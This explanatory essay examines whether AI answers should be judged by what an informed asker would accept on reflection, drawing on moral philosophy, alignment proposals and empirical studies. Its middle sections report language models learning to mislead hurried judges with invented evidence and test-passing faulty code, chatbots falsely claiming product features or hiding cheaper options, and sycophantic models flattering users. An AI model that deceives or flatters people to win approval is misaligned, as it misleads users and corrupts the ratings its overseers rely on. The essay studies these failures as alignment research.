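# Reflective endorsement by an informed asker as the standard for a good answer

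## What does it mean to judge an answer by what its asker would accept on reflection?

Reflective endorsement is a proposed standard for an AI system's answers. Under this standard, the best answer to a question is the one the asker would accept after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through, which may not be the one she likes on first reading. The proposal draws on the work of moral philosophers, who have long explained what is good for a person in terms of what she would want if she knew more. It also draws on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, where researchers adopted the same idea to describe an aim that nobody knows how to write down directly.

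### Why an answerer needs a standard

The simplest setting is a question-answering AI, or oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition limits what the system may do but doesn't specify which of the countless possible replies it should return. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, argued against people who hoped that an oracle could do without goals. An oracle has to pick its answer from all possible responses, and almost all of those are worthless, so something in its design must favour a few of them. A person who glances at a watch and says "7:30" notices no goal at work, but still relies on the wish to answer and the skill of reading a watch.

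Some questions ask for a fact and others ask what to do. *Oracle AI*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a "question-answerer" from an "advisor", which works out what we ought to do, but concedes that the two may be hard to tell apart. Everyday questions often mix the two kinds. Suppose Ana, who has back pain, asks, "Should I have the operation?" The factual part of her question is how often the operation works for people in her condition. The evaluative part is whether that chance is worth the risk to her, given what she fears, what she can put up with and what she hopes to do again. Reporting only a success rate would not answer her question.

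In practice, developers settle much of what counts as a good answer through human ratings. A language model produces several answers to the same question, and people score them or say which they prefer. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, including for answers that no person has seen. They then adjust the first model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that it more often produces answers that the reward model scores highly. Nobody has to write down what a good answer is. The working standard is whatever influenced the raters, who usually decide within minutes and often are not the people who asked.

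That procedure resembles the first of three candidate standards, immediate approval, which is the asker's rating of an answer on first reading. This rating is easy to collect and respects Ana's view of her own affairs. But she gives it before she can tell whether the answer is correct, so she may rate a warm and confident answer above an accurate one.

Truth is the obvious alternative, and it suits the factual part of Ana's question well, since the operation has some rate of success whether or not she likes it. It does less to choose among answers. A reply that recited the history of spinal surgery could be true in every sentence and of no use to her. Nor is it clear what would make an answer to the evaluative part true, unless it were something about Ana herself. (A philosopher who believes in independent facts about what Ana should do will reply that those facts are the standard, and that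 her acceptance is at best a sign of them.)

Reflective endorsement covers both parts with one test. Once informed, Ana would not accept a false success rate, and she would weigh the risk by her own concerns. But the test relies on the judgment of a hypothetical Ana who knows more and has thought longer than the real one, so how good the standard is depends on how we describe her.

### Where the idea comes from

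Philosophers proposed such hypothetical judges long before anyone needed them for machines. Kawall notes that readers have treated both David Hume and Adam Smith as ideal observer theorists, and that Roderick Firth gave perhaps the best-known explicit defence of the view in 1952. On Firth's account, to call an act right is to say how an ideal observer would react to it. An encyclopedia-style entry at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, lists the observer's traits: it knows every non-moral fact, perceives and imagines everything vividly, has no stake in the matter, feels no partial passions, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Such a judge might suit a question of justice, but it is a poor fit for Ana. She wants to know whether the risk is worth it *to her*, and an observer with no stake in her back lacks much of what bears on that.

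Richard Brandt held an ideal observer view in his early work, but later based the test on the person's own desires. He proposed that she bring the relevant information to mind, repeatedly and vividly, and see which of her desires survive. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, turned the ideal judge into an adviser. He imagines a person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+, who has full knowledge of A and his circumstances, unlimited imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. The test is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual position, not what A+ wants for himself. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows both things. He also knows how little Lonnie will enjoy clear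 liquids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. Philosophers still dispute the analysis, as Zhuang does in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025).

Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and says that his "volition" is for box B. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the volition of humankind as a whole, meaning roughly what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He used the term "distance" for how far a volition lies from the person's present views. The distance is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained, medium if they would first need long education and argument, and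 long if they would find the result incomprehensible. He thought that a friend helping Fred should go no further than the short distance, and should accept Fred's decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. He did not think that this precaution was right for a machine.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano then tried to make the idea exact. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) proposes a precise goal for an AI. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find it out. Christiano did not consider the goal adequate, but he thought it was the first precise one that was "not terrible". In 2014 he proposed a more practical version in a post preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In it, a human, Hugh, oversees an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he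 considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, Christiano wrote the target as a function V(a), the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* a good action "upon reflection". He noted that a formal definition of V requires formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". Giving an answer is an action, so V applies to answers without modification.

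### The schema and its blanks

All of these proposals for judging by a better-placed version of someone have a common shape. For answers it is this:

*An answer a to a question q is good for an asker h if I(h) would accept a.*

Here *I* is the idealisation, the rule that turns the actual asker into the informed asker. The schema only sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable, and an informed Ana might accept a dozen replies. An answerer that must choose one needs to rank them, which is why Christiano's V measures the *extent* of approval.

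The schema excludes nothing until someone specifies *I*. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves. One could call even that an extrapolation of Fred's volition. At least five things need to be specified.

- *Whose views does the reflection start from?* Ana's, presumably, for Ana's back. A question about a family home or a public budget has more than one interested party, and Yudkowsky's own scheme starts from everybody. Even Ana alone may weigh a risk differently on a bad day than on a good one. A machine also needs some way to pick her out. In Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*, Christiano suggests defining the user as a mapping from inputs to outputs, with a set of examples and a rule for learning the mapping from them.

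- *What does the informed asker know?* Railton's A+ knows everything relevant, and critics doubt that a person could survive so much knowledge as recognisably herself. Christiano's V post on Arbital asks for far less. Suppose that an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To guide the choice, the judge need only work out which box is likelier to hold it, given the AI's evidence and at least as much time to think. Judging a whole possible future is harder. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of an entire world by how good its author would judge it after idealised reflection, and that might require more learning than humanity yet has.

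- *How does she think?* She might reason alone, consult friends, run experiments or use AI assistants. The most careful description is in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*. A person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it with all the usual tools, plus a function J that instantly returns an answer to any other question she puts to it. Write R(J) for the question-answering function that results. J reflects her considered judgement if J = R(J), so that more reflection of the same kind leaves every answer where it was. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may answer at random. It does not guarantee a sensible one, and Christiano describes a possible J that returns the same corrupting message to every question.

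- *How long does she take?* Christiano's own figures run from "a few hours" to a few days, to week-long sessions with AI helpers, to a deliberation in which the user might grow smarter and simulate an entire civilisation. He worried that very long reflection could change what a person cares about, or convince her that she was living in a simulation. Too little time has its own cost. He doubted that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would be any better than the child's first reaction, and thought that an adult with only seconds to answer would do badly too.

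- *What exactly does she say yes to?* The verdict could be "this is correct", "I am glad I was told this", or "this is what my actual self should be told".

The choice of verdict can change which answer wins. A forty-page review of the surgical evidence might be correct throughout, but an informed Ana would want her actual self, who is in pain and has an appointment on Thursday, to hear four clear sentences. Gladness is an awkward test for a fully informed judge, because no answer tells her anything new. Railton saw the same difficulty, noting that A+ presumably wants no further information for himself, since he already has it all, though he might well want it for A. This favours the adviser's verdict, which is about what Ana should be told. But an informed Ana might decide that her actual self would recover better on a comforting falsehood, a risk that the verdict "this is correct" avoids.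 Anyone who adopts the adviser's verdict has to say whether such an answer counts as good.

### The standard and the estimate

In Christiano's example, Arthur acts on a prediction of how Hugh would rate his actions. Hugh doesn't actually rate them and may be on the beach. Similarly, an answerer may believe that an informed Ana would accept an answer when she would not. Better prediction can fix that mistake, but even an answerer that predicts her perfectly can fail if the idealisation describes a judge whose approval is not worth having.

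A small theorem in Christiano's question-answering post on Arbital makes the division precise. An AI, A, faces a series of yes-or-no decisions. At each one, it predicts which choice the user would think best after very long deliberation and takes the likelier answer. Suppose the deliberating user scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and picks between the two choices at random, with the gap between their probabilities equal to the gap between the scores of what would follow. Suppose also that another system, B, achieves a higher expected score. If we run B and compare the two systems at every decision it meets, B's advantage in the probability of matching the user's verdict, added up over the whole run, equals its advantage in score, because the intermediate terms cancel. So B must be the better predictor on those questions. Any flaw in A that better prediction would not fix lies in the model of the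 user or the account of her deliberation. These are also the hardest parts to check, since nobody can carry out a deliberation of that length and compare the result.

However, the two cannot be designed completely separately. In Christiano's 2014 post on Arbital, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the action that is actually best 1 and any other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. The rating doesn't account for how bad a collapse would be. Christiano suggests that Hugh penalize risks that were unreasonable given what Arthur knew, make his ratings reflect how good or bad the possible outcomes are, or preferably do both.

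Ana's case has the same structure. Suppose the answerer thinks the operation has a 60% chance of relieving her pain and a 40% chance of doing lasting damage, and the informed Ana knows which would happen. If she only marks the advice right or wrong, "have the operation" is the better answer because it has a 60% chance of being right, however terrible the damage would be. If she instead scores relief at 1, staying as she is at 0 and lasting damage at −3, "have the operation" has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. Advising against it scores 0, so that is the better answer.

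## How far does immediate approval depart from better-informed judgement?

Developers would have little reason to look beyond immediate approval if people's first reactions usually agreed with what they thought later. Several groups of researchers have measured how much the two differ. The cleanest experiments used questions with a known right answer, so a better-informed judge was someone who had more time or had seen how things turned out.

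### Convincing answers and correct ones

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied judges who were short of time. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human ratings. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and judges had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. Another model wrote short programs, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. The researchers checked the reading judgements against answers that several people had agreed on without a time limit, and the program judgements against a much longer set of tests than any judge would write.

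After the training, judges approved of the models' work more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions (under two versions of the reward) and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness hardly changed. Wen and colleagues then looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Under one version of the reward, judges accepted 41.0% of the wrong reading answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. For programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Training with that version of the reward also raised the judges' error rate on reading answers from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

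The judges did not put in less effort after the models were trained. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the programs after. But the trained reading model backed its wrong answers with invented evidence and more consistent arguments, and the trained programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the few simple tests people tried. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often, which suggests that the ratings caused the problem. The models were small ones from 2023, so the exact percentages are out of date, but the mechanism is more lasting. Training on a hurried judge's approval makes that approval a less reliable guide than it was before.

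### Learning how the advice turned out

A judge may lack information as well as time. Someone rating advice usually doesn't know what will happen if she follows it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of telling her. Before the judge rates a conversation, a language model simulates what the customer did next and how it went, and the judge sees the result.

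They built three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each, a customer has a firm requirement and can pick one of three options or none. The chatbot has a table of each option's price and eight features, such as a television's resolution, the freshness of a restaurant's pasta or whether a course ends in a certificate. The customer cannot see the features, so she has to ask. Some entries are "not specified", and a chatbot can fill these gaps with favourable guesses.

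Liang and colleagues score the customer's choice by what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something without the required feature scores −1. Buying something with the feature scores the lowest price available for that feature, divided by the price the customer paid. In one dialogue they published, a simulated customer needs an 8K television, and the two sets known to have 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one would score 1, and buying the other would score about 0.77 (1,438/1,860). A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that a third set, at $1,010, also had 8K, although the table didn't specify its resolution, and she bought it.

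The theory behind the method compares two ways of estimating how well things will go for the asker. Here *z* is her state of mind when the conversation ends, and EU(*s*, *z*) is the utility she can expect if the world is in state *s* and she acts as a person in that state of mind would.

- *Foresight value* is the average of EU(*s*, *z*) over the states of the world that she believes in, weighted by how likely she thinks they are, given *z*.
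- *Hindsight value* is the average of EU(*s*, *z*) over states that a separate simulator generates.

The chatbot's words help to form *z*, so they affect both averages by affecting what she does. They also affect the foresight value by changing what she believes about the world. Telling her that the $1,010 set has 8K raises her rating because she expects to enjoy it more, even though the television is no better. The simulator's input can leave out the conversation, so that a false claim changes the hindsight value only through what she buys. If she buys the set and it lacks 8K, she has made a bad purchase.

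This is also why an imperfect simulator can help. Suppose it wrongly reports 8K for one television in ten. Some bad purchases will then earn good ratings, but those ratings don't depend on how the chatbot described the television, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. When Liang and colleagues replaced their large simulator with the small model they were training, average true utility in the marketplace fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which was still far above the −0.71 that resulted from immediate ratings. But a simulator that consistently and wrongly reported 8K for cheap televisions would train a chatbot to recommend them, even if the chatbot described them honestly.

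The bound on the error in comparing two policies shrinks as the judge sees more of the aftermath. If the judge sees *N* steps, the error is at most γ^(*N*+1)(*r*_max − *r*_min)/(1 − γ), where *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step, and γ, a number below 1, is the factor that multiplies a reward's weight for each further step into the future. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for a judge who sees no aftermath and about 0.05 for one who sees fifty steps. The proof assumes that the customer's preferences stay fixed.

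For training, a large language model acted as both the customers and the judge. Liang and colleagues checked its judgements by giving ten scenarios to people, thirty per scenario, and the majority chose the same shop as the model every time. In the marketplace, a seven-billion-parameter chatbot trained on immediate ratings ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71, as already mentioned. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, so these customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight training lowered the average rating to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. In the restaurant and course settings, too, ordinary training raised immediate satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight training raised utility.

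The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop in ten marketplace scenarios, half of them with an ordinarily trained chatbot and half with a hindsight-trained one. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which determined the regret rate.

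| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots, and would have slightly preferred the worse one. Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings correlated positively with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but they found no significant correlation for the ordinarily trained one. This suggests that first impressions can be informative, provided that the answerer has not learned to produce good ones.

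These numbers support only limited conclusions. The experimenters set the participants' requirements, no participant received a television, and half finished the session in under five minutes. "Hindsight" meant learning one fact. The models were small, and the gaps may differ in size for current systems. Each task also had an answer that anyone could check against a table, but only the factual part of Ana's question about her back has such an answer.

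The larger reservation is that the model holds the customer's preferences fixed, so she can discover that her television lacks 8K but can't decide that she never needed it, or that she would rather have spent the money on her sister. Seeing an outcome is different from reflecting on one's values. Ana might have the operation, come through it well, and still conclude that she had given in to other people's impatience with her pain, but rating the answer in hindsight wouldn't prompt her to consider this.

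Hindsight can still miss a bad answer when the asker learns only part of the truth. In another of the published dialogues, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot told him that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. He bought the $950 model, and it met his requirement. A buyer who learns only about the item he bought has no reason to complain, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of hindsight may still reward a chatbot for concealing information.

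### Ratings from ordinary use

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of the company's own expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

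In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The episode is suggestive but imperfect evidence. Several changes were made together, and OpenAI thought that their combination had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Its account also gives no figures for how the users who liked the update felt about it a week later. The better-informed judgement came from testers with long experience of the models, who were judging on behalf of others.

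Thumbs-up clicks also have more mundane faults. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production team's attempt to train chatbots on predicted clicks. Users often left an early clarifying question unrated and saved their thumbs-up for the concrete answer, so the predictor scored long replies above questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, while saying thank you and goodnight, and the predictor learned to give flattery high scores. The team ended up using the predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies. An answerer trained directly on such clicks would be slow to ask Ana how far she can walk, which it needs to know before advising her. Even so, *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve people's well-being, describes training as still relying on ratings from a single session.

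The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and academic co-authors. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which covers conversations that could distort a user's beliefs and ones in which the user left moral judgements or decisions that depended on personal values to the AI. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, though milder cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

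The team also classified a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when the transcript showed signs that users had adopted a false belief, and most of those the team described went on believing it. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI had drafted, and then felt that "it wasn't me".

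This is roughly what one would expect if ratings fall only when people notice that something has gone wrong. But the comparison is partly circular, because the classifier often identified the second kind of case by the user's regret, and regretful people give poor ratings. Each thumbs-up also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues raise the possibility that the high ratings reflect a lasting human wish to defer. If so, some of these users would approve of the conversation even after full reflection, and their judgement would conflict with the researchers' definition of disempowerment.

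A more careful training signal would also do less badly than raw clicks suggest. The same team took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 candidate replies to prompts that invited disempowering ones. The share of disempowering replies barely changed, so the reward model neither strongly favoured them nor filtered them out.

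### Asking the same people again

People may not correct their ratings of a sycophantic system as they get used to it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which participants discussed personal problems with an AI twelve times over three weeks. Each was assigned a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version. Participants rated the sycophantic version as more helpful throughout, and felt increasingly understood by it. Over the same weeks, the sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group did, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance, but it shows how harm can build up outside the conversation, where ratings of the conversation don't measure it. In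 a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three versions chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

Some of an AI's initial appeal fades with familiarity. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which an AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood more than one that avoided it, but the improvement shrank with each session and brought no lasting gain in well-being. Repeated ratings may therefore move towards a person's later view on one measure and stay the same on another.

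A more direct method is to go back to people after they have acted. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks for a rating just after a conversation with a chatbot. It asks again when it detects an email that seems to be about the same matter, such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks and produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust in the answer changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those (p = .045). Relevance changed in 54 pairs, falling in 36 and rising in 18.

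With only eight participants and several measures, one result at p = .045 is weak evidence that trust generally falls. The interviews are more informative because they show why participants changed their minds. One had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to her colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Another discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several papers and raised his rating of the chatbot's accuracy. A third found that the repeated surveys had made her warier of flattering feedback. The first two had learned something about the answer, while the third had changed her standards, partly because of the surveys.

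### Which later judgement?

The third participant's case makes it hard to treat the later rating as the true one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on decades of psychology to argue that people often have no settled preference for a rating to reveal, and form one on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For instance, they choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Ana might hear her surgeon's figures in one form on Monday and in the other on Thursday. If that changes her view of the operation, her view on Thursday is no more her real preference than her view on Monday.

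*Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as a person's support for a course of events, judged from her preferences at some final time *T*, and notes that the verdict therefore depends on which *T* one picks. Six weeks after surgery, Ana may be sore, bored and sorry she agreed to it. A year later she may be walking the dog again and glad she had the operation. Both judgements are better informed than the rating she gave when she first read the answer.

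The studies used very different judges. Wen and colleagues relied on readers with no time limit, Liang and colleagues on shoppers with one extra fact, and Sharma and colleagues on a language model applying the researchers' definition. No study compared its judge with the others on the same answers. Each found faults that immediate approval had missed, which is a good reason to stop treating it as the standard wherever people cannot check an answer on the spot. But developers still have to choose an idealisation, and the evidence so far doesn't favour one over another.

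## Does reflective acceptance make an answer right, or only show that it is right?

Suppose that an informed Ana would accept the answer "have the operation". Her acceptance can be understood in two ways. On the *tracking* reading, the answer is right or wrong whatever she thinks of it, and reflection makes her good at telling which. On the *constituting* reading, the answer is right because she would accept it, and there is no further fact for her to get wrong. The difference is like that between a good exit poll, which shows who has won an election, and the votes, which determine the winner.

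The schema that an answer is good for an asker if her informed self would accept it fits both readings, because it links goodness to acceptance without specifying why they go together. Philosophers usually mark the constituting reading by adding a "because". *On the limits of idealized values* defines "idealizing subjectivism" as the view that something is intrinsically valuable, relative to a person, "if and only if, and because" she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealisation. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, makes the same distinction for well-being. Subjectivists, in his sense, hold that a person's desires *ground* what is good for her and do not merely track it.

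A developer can use the schema without choosing between these readings as long as the informed asker's predicted verdict doesn't conflict with other evidence. When it does, the developer has to decide whether the answerer should follow the verdict or the other evidence.

### Truth as what people would accept

For factual questions, most people would take the tracking reading for granted. The operation relieves pain in some share of patients like Ana, and her reflections don't change that share. But some philosophers have explained truth in terms of acceptance. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, wrote in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that the truth is the opinion on which all who investigate are fated to agree in the end. Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), described truth as idealised rational acceptability, meaning roughly that a statement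 is true if people would have good reason to accept it in conditions ideal for finding out. He compared those conditions to the frictionless planes of physics, which we can approach but never reach. Putnam was arguing against the idea that a theory could pass every test anyone might set and still be false.

Neither philosopher had a single asker in mind. Peirce meant a whole community investigating without limit, a far more demanding standard than Ana's acceptance after a few days with a stack of medical journals. So even someone who accepts his theory of truth has no reason to think that whatever an informed Ana would accept is true.

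There are also good reasons to doubt the theory. "Ideal conditions" are hard to define. If they are simply the conditions in which people arrive at the truth, the theory uses truth to explain truth. If we define them independently, for example as having all the evidence and plenty of time, people in those conditions might still be wrong about some things. The theory also seems to get the order of explanation backwards. If all investigators would eventually agree that the operation works for 60% of patients, the natural explanation is that it does.

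An argument that Frederic Fitch published in 1963 adds a logical difficulty. Suppose that a childhood fall started the damage to Ana's back, and that nobody ever knows this. Then the statement "the fall started the damage, and nobody ever knows that it did" is true. But nobody could know the whole statement, because knowing its first half would make its second half false. So if there is one truth that nobody ever knows, there is another that nobody *could* know. Defenders of ideal-acceptance theories usually respond by making an exception for statements of this kind. Putnam gave up his version of the theory in the 1990s.

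For an answerer, the trouble is more practical. Acceptance and truth can come apart in at least three ordinary situations.

Sometimes the available evidence can't settle a question. If Ana asks whether the fall started the damage, and there are no scans or witnesses from the time, either "yes" or "no" is true, but an informed Ana would accept neither. Peirce considered such lost facts and thought it unphilosophical to assume that investigation would never settle them if it went far enough. But this general hope about investigation doesn't supply the evidence missing in Ana's case. An informed Ana would still accept the reply "nobody can tell", which is surely the best reply to give her. Her acceptance can therefore identify a good answer without showing whether the fall started the damage.

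An asker may also hold a belief that she would keep against all evidence. Someone who is certain on religious grounds that the earth is six thousand years old might read every geology book and remain certain. Her informed self would then reject the correct answer to a question about the age of a rock. We could stipulate that her informed self responds to evidence as she should, but that presumably means in whatever way tends to lead to true beliefs, so the stipulation would rely on an independent standard of truth.

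Then there are true answers that the asker would rather not have heard. Ana might ask whether she hurt her back by insisting on moving a piano herself. If the answer is yes, her informed self could agree that it is correct and still wish that nobody had told her. On the tracking reading, her wish bears on whether the answerer should volunteer the information, but it has no bearing on whether the information is true. (Acceptance can also fail for a stranger reason, when becoming informed changes the very fact she asked about, as it would if she asked how little she knows about spines.)

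Despite these cases, reflection is still useful for factual questions. An informed asker is good, and often very good, at recognizing a right answer, but other methods can be better.

### Enoch's watch

The constituting reading is much more attractive for the evaluative part of Ana's question. It is hard to believe that the operation could be worth the risk *to her* if she would never care about what it offered, however well she understood it. But in *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch argued that people who take this reading have no good reason to idealise the asker.

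In Enoch's example, someone who wants to know the time can make a watch more reliable by charging its battery or cleaning the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a watch in good order is more likely to match it. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, there would be no point in charging the battery, or at least not for this reason, since whatever the watch showed would be right. Enoch concluded that the natural reason for improving a procedure applies only where the procedure tracks something independent of it. Giving Ana more information and more time to think looks like servicing the watch. But if her verdict makes the answer right, that reason doesn't apply, and it is unclear why we shouldn't use the verdict she has today.

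The obvious reply is that today's verdict may be bad. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, argues that if an act is wrong for someone whenever she happens to disapprove of it, she can never be mistaken, so moral progress is impossible and reflection is unnecessary. Enoch agreed that actual attitudes give hopeless results and was willing to grant that idealised ones give the right results, but he did not think this was enough. We could adjust any number of theories until they matched our judgements about cases, so a theory needs something else in its favour.

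He also thought that the usual motives for a constituting view support using the actual person's responses. Railton wanted a person's good to engage her, and Bernard Williams wanted a person's reasons to be able to explain what she does. The actual Ana is the one who has to find the operation worthwhile and who decides whether to sign the consent form. On Enoch's account, philosophers start with her actual responses, find that these give the wrong answers, and then add a hypothetical Ana as a patch.

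A more promising defence, which Sobel credits to David Lewis, appeals to what people already do when they are unsure whether something would be good for them. They try to imagine it fully, and they trust their desires more afterwards. Enoch answered that the best explanation of this habit is that people believe, perhaps falsely, in independent facts about value, and think that imagination helps to detect them. But he conceded that a philosopher may call ordinary thought about value confused and offer a replacement that keeps the habit and drops the belief. This is a large concession, because Railton, Brandt and Lewis had all presented their theories in roughly this spirit.

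### The ice-cream test

Sobel thinks Enoch overlooked the best reason for idealising. Informing the asker helps her track something independent, namely what the options would be like, but this is not itself a fact about value.

His example is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that lingering toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. The tester can even run the test double-blind, so that nobody can steer it towards a favourite. Each precaution helps her taste each flavour as it is, and none requires that one flavour be best independently of her liking it.

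Sobel applies the same reasoning to desires in general. A person who wants something because she misunderstands it wants it as she imagines it, not as it is. If a thing is good for her because she wants it, then it matters whether she really wants that thing. Suppose Ana wants the operation because she pictures a week in bed followed by long walks, but recovery would take four months. She wants an operation with a one-week recovery, which no surgeon can offer her.

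He also denies that the actual Ana's uninformed wishes are more truly her own. People visiting a strange town ask the locals where to eat, and a visitor would be very odd to refuse their advice on the grounds that any wish it produced would be alien to her. It also seems unlikely that philosophers chose informed desires to get answers they had already settled on. Critics of these theories constantly complain that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want, which would make informed desires a poor choice for anyone trying to guarantee a particular answer.

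I find it hard to see what is wrong with this as a defence of giving Ana information.

This defence is narrower than most of the AI proposals require. Sobel says an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it cannot guarantee an accurate forecast of the options. Yudkowsky's proposal and Christiano's longest deliberation also change the person judging, which could alter what an asker cares about as well as what she knows about her options. The ice-cream test gives no reason to treat the result as her verdict.

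### Enoch's rejoinder and later defences

Enoch was not persuaded. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he repeats the complaint that philosophers who build value out of people's responses usually privilege some actual responses over others. In 2005 he had already asked philosophers who count only a person's intrinsic desires, or only the desires she identifies with, why those desires should count and not the rest. One can ask the same about accurately informed desires. Sobel admits that a misinformed person does, in an ordinary sense, desire the thing she is wrong about. His case therefore rests on the claim that such a desire is defective as a desire, because it does not respond to what its object is like. That is plausible for Ana and her imaginary week in bed, but a determined critic can still call it one more way of privileging some desires over others.

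Another defence lets the actual person choose the idealisation. Connie Rosati's version, as Sobel describes it, counts the desires that someone would have in conditions that she herself finds authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. *On the limits of idealized values* similarly holds that your hypothetical selves cannot tell you what to value "unless you choose to let them". Ana presumably wants to be guided by what she would think if she understood the recovery, but she may not want to be guided by what she would think after a century of philosophy.

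The debate resumed in 2026, when the journal *Prolegomena* published a symposium on a book by Marko Jurjako. He defends a constituting view of reasons for action, on which a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact when she is rational. Jurjako (2026) grants in *Précis of the Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* that believers in independent value can easily answer Enoch by saying that idealisation describes the conditions in which we could find out the facts. He gives his own answers in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2026).

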